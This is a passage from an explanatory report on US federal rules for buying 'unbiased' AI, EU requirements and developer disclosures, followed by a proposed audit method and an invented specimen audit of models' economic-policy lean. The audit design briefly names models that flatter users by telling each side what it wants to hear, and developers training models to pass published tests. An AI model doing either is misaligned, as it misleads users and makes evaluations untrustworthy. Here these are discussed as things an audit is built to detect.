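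The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set out the details that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The document divides the information that agencies can seek from vendors roughly as follows.

| Agencies' duty | Information |
|---|---|
| Must request | An acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards, which usually summarise training, risks and test scores; guides for users; a way for users to report answers that violate the principles |
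| May also request | System prompts; training steps that affect factual accuracy; the kinds of output that filters restrict; results and methods of bias tests; changes made by a reseller; any training outside the United States |
| Should avoid requiring, where practicable | Model weights and other sensitive technical data |

A vendor could supply everything in the first row without disclosing any measurement of political lean. Even an agency that asked for bias tests might receive only even-handedness scores, because the only example OMB gives of a suitable method is comparing pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo doesn't require a separate result for economic policy.

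The memo exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it there too. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### How agencies applied the rules in 2026

OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its buyers in a May letter. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, took longer because vendors objected to its proposed contract clause.

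GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), came out in March. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles and, on request, to hand over documents on their models' known biases, including political ones, and on how they tested for violations. The June draft was stricter about neutrality. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, it required contractors to "ensure" compliance and listed ways ideological content might enter a model, such as training data selection and fine-tuning.

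Many contractors resell or host models they did not train. As Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, told GSA that such companies generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. This objection is fair because a reseller can add a system prompt or a filter but can't change the developer's choice of pretraining text or annotators.

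GSA largely conceded this point. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause, which GSA released in late September. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and must have it acknowledge uncertainty. The clause drops the ban on embedding ideological judgements, but GSA can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

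The GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. It covers purchases of chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House rules is mandatory but that each part of the department can adapt the template contract language to its needs. Two offices could therefore ask the same vendor for different evidence, which would make their findings hard to compare.

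### Exposing a lean or imposing one

In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the same instructions for analysing policy documents. Each model had to divide weight among five aspects of each policy, including antitrust and economic resilience. Grok put more than 70% of the weight on a single aspect per bill, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise that a policy had several goals. An agency that switched vendors could therefore receive a different account of the same bill, and staff who rely on these summaries would want to know that. These differences aren't a political lean, and Carvão and colleagues can't say whether training, system prompts or chance variation caused them.

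Critics of the rules mostly accept the case for testing but object to the vague standard. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomes bias evaluations but worries that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, though the final version leaves less room for this than the drafts did.

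Tariffs show how that could happen in economics. Suppose a model is asked about import duties and explains that domestic buyers usually bear much of the cost. The truth-seeking principle supports this answer if it reflects the evidence. But an official in an administration that favours tariffs might call it unsolicited ideological content. A vendor afraid of losing a contract might then soften the answer without any order from GSA. If it made the same change to its public products, people outside government would get the softer answer too.

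Secret tests would make this pressure harder to detect. GSA's March draft allowed the government to keep its test questions and methods secret. Some secrecy is justified because a developer could train a model to pass a published test, but a vendor that fails a secret test can't check whether the questions were fair.

Other critics think the rules are too weak. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves, sets no minimum level of detail for model cards and gives the public little information. Hickok, whose organisation campaigns on AI policy, also accuses the government of applying its standard selectively. A coalition that included the organisation complained to OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, but agencies kept using it.

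Hickok's example of a weak disclosure is xAI's updated model card for Grok 4.1, which does not contain the word "bias". A buyer who relied on the card would have had no warning that Grok 4.1 agreed with economists much less often than Grok 4 did.

Hickok also criticises OMB for asking agencies to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". This leaves a gap, though a temporary one for contracts that agencies extend, because OMB wants the new terms added before any extension. xAI's 18-month federal contract, signed in September 2025, could run until early 2027 without the new terms.

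Both groups of critics have a point, and one rule could address both concerns. It could require vendors to publish each model's measured lean, along with the questions and methods behind it, without setting a target. Buyers would learn about hidden differences, and officials would have less opportunity to reward models for agreeing with the government. The executive order's disclosure option is a step in this direction, but OMB's minimum requirements don't include these measurements.

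### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to measure or disclose their models' political lean. Nor does the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

The closest requirement is that developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of the content they trained on, including the main sources. These summaries could show that two developers used different kinds of text, but not whether the text favoured price controls or free trade.

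Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should also assess the risk of harmful manipulation, such as using a model to deceive large numbers of people. Consistently recommending rent control isn't necessarily manipulation. The Act separately classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, with duties starting in December 2027, but a general assistant that answers questions about taxes is not usually built for that purpose.

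### What developers disclose voluntarily

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. A reader can infer from these values that a model should help with an essay for or against a wealth tax and should not misstate the evidence, but not what the model will forecast if asked whether the tax would reduce investment.

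Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, addresses politics more directly. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and avoid volunteering opinions. It should also present several perspectives where there is no consensus. Someone has to decide which economic questions have a consensus, though. If one developer's models treat the harm from rent control as established and another's treat it as disputed, both could follow this rule and give users different answers.

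Published system prompts are more specific, and researchers can use them to test what the instructions do, as *The New York Times* did with Grok. But not all developers publish their prompts, and a prompt that never mentions economics gives no information about any lean a model acquired in training.

All three kinds of document describe what a developer intends or instructs. Checking what training did to a closed model requires access to its earlier versions, which the public does not have. Some outsiders may now be able to get that access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to its employees'. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Assessors with enough access could ask a model the same questions about tariffs before and after post-training. However,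 these groups mainly study dangerous capabilities, deception and the inner workings of models, and their assignments do not appear to include political lean.

### What an audit report should contain

A useful audit would measure the lean directly and give readers enough detail to check the result. The table lists what the report should contain and the error each element prevents.

| Element | Error it prevents |
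|---|---|
| A public plan, registered before testing, that fixes the items, scoring and main comparisons | Picking the questions or models that give the most striking result |
| Equal numbers of items on which "yes" is intervention-leaning and market-leaning | Mistaking a habit of agreeing for a lean |
| Separate results for forecasts and recommendations | Treating different priorities as factual mistakes |
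| At least five wordings of each item, in both multiple-choice and free-text form | Mistaking a reaction to one phrase or format for an opinion |
| Some prompts that reveal the user's politics | Missing a model that tells each side what it wants to hear |
| At least three models per developer, of similar sizes and ages across developers | Blaming the developer for one unusual, small or old model |
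| At least three answers to each prompt | Mistaking chance variation for a difference |
| Refusal rates for each policy area | Missing a gap that refusals create or hide |
| Graders from at least three developers, with a human check | Relying on one grader's political errors or preference for its own style |
| Results for each policy area, with margins of error | Letting opposite leans cancel out, or treating noise as a lean |
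| Exact model versions, test dates, system prompts and search settings | Applying the result to a product that nobody tested |
| A rerun at each release | Treating an old result as current |

The plan must define "intervention-leaning" for every item by economic content, not by party, which matters especially for tariffs. Two economists with different politics could code the items independently, and the auditors could drop any that the economists code differently.

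The items can include statements from Chicago Booth's panels, but the audit also needs new ones that models have not seen in training. The auditors should keep some of the new items private so that developers can't train on them. They can publish a cryptographic hash of the private items in advance, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file is edited. This would let them prove that they did not change the items after seeing the results. Once they replace the private items, they should release the old ones so that developers and critics can check whether they were fair. GSA could use the same method for its own tests.

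An audit needs at least three models per developer, and three is enough only if the audit covers enough developers. With three models from each of two developers, there are only ten ways to divide the six into two equal groups, so a permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.1. Adding two more developers with three models each raises the number of possible groupings to 15,400.

### A specimen report

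The following report and all its numbers are invented. An agency wants to choose between assistants from developers P and Q. The auditors also test models from R and S to help them estimate how much models from the same developer usually differ.

| Specimen entry | Invented details |
|---|---|
| Plan | Registered on 2 November 2026; the main comparison is P against Q in four policy areas |
| Test dates | 16–20 November 2026 |
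| Models | 12: a current small model, a current large model and the previous large model from each of P, Q, R and S, with version numbers in an appendix |
| Items | 160, with 40 per policy area, half forecasts and half recommendations; "yes" is intervention-leaning on half of each |
| Prompts | Five wordings, two multiple-choice and three free-text, each asked three times, for 28,800 answers in all |
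| Settings | The vendor's standard system prompt, with search turned off |
| Graders | One model from each of three developers outside the audit; two people check 600 free-text answers |
| Extra tests | Smaller runs without system prompts and with users who state their politics |

Scores run from 0 (most market-leaning) to 100 (most intervention-leaning). The averages leave out refusals. The last column shows how far the gap could move if every refusal were scored 0 or 100.

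| Policy area (invented results) | P | Q | Gap, P minus Q (95% interval) | Refusals, P and Q | Possible gap given refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and jobs | 64 | 50 | +14 (+5 to +23) | 4%, 6% | +8 to +18 |
| Trade | 37 | 45 | −8 (−15 to −1) | 5%, 31% | −27 to +9 |
| Taxes and debt | 60 | 54 | +6 (−6 to +18) | 6%, 9% | −2 to +13 |
| Rents and prices | 43 | 43 | 0 (−9 to +9) | 3%, 5% | −4 to +4 |
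| Average of the four | 51 | 48 | +3 (−4 to +10) | 5%, 13% | −6 to +11 |

P's models lean clearly further towards intervention than Q's on wages and jobs, although the bottom row makes the two look much alike. Refusals could not reverse that gap, which the three graders put at 12, 14 and 16 points. It was still 13 points without the system prompts, so the prompts explain little of it.

The trade result is much less secure, even though its 95% interval excludes zero. Q's models refused almost a third of the trade questions, and the missing answers could have reversed the gap. The graders also disagreed, with estimates of −3, −8 and −13. And because the auditors tested four policy areas, they had four chances to find a difference by luck. A standard correction for this raises the p-value for trade from about 0.03 to 0.09, above the usual 5% threshold. The p-value for wages and jobs rises from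 about 0.01 to 0.03, which is still below the threshold.

On wages and jobs, the gap between P's and Q's models is 4 points on forecasts and 24 on recommendations. The models mostly predict similar effects from a higher minimum wage but differ on whether the government should introduce one. The agency could reasonably use either developer's models to summarise research on wages, but should be more careful about asking them for policy recommendations.

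The agency would also need to know when the result is out of date. Suppose Q releases a new large model in February 2027, and it scores 58 on wages and jobs, eight points above its predecessor's score in November. If the auditors have switched to newer graders since then, they should use them to regrade the predecessor's saved answers. If those answers now score five points higher, only three of the eight points reflect a change in Q's model.
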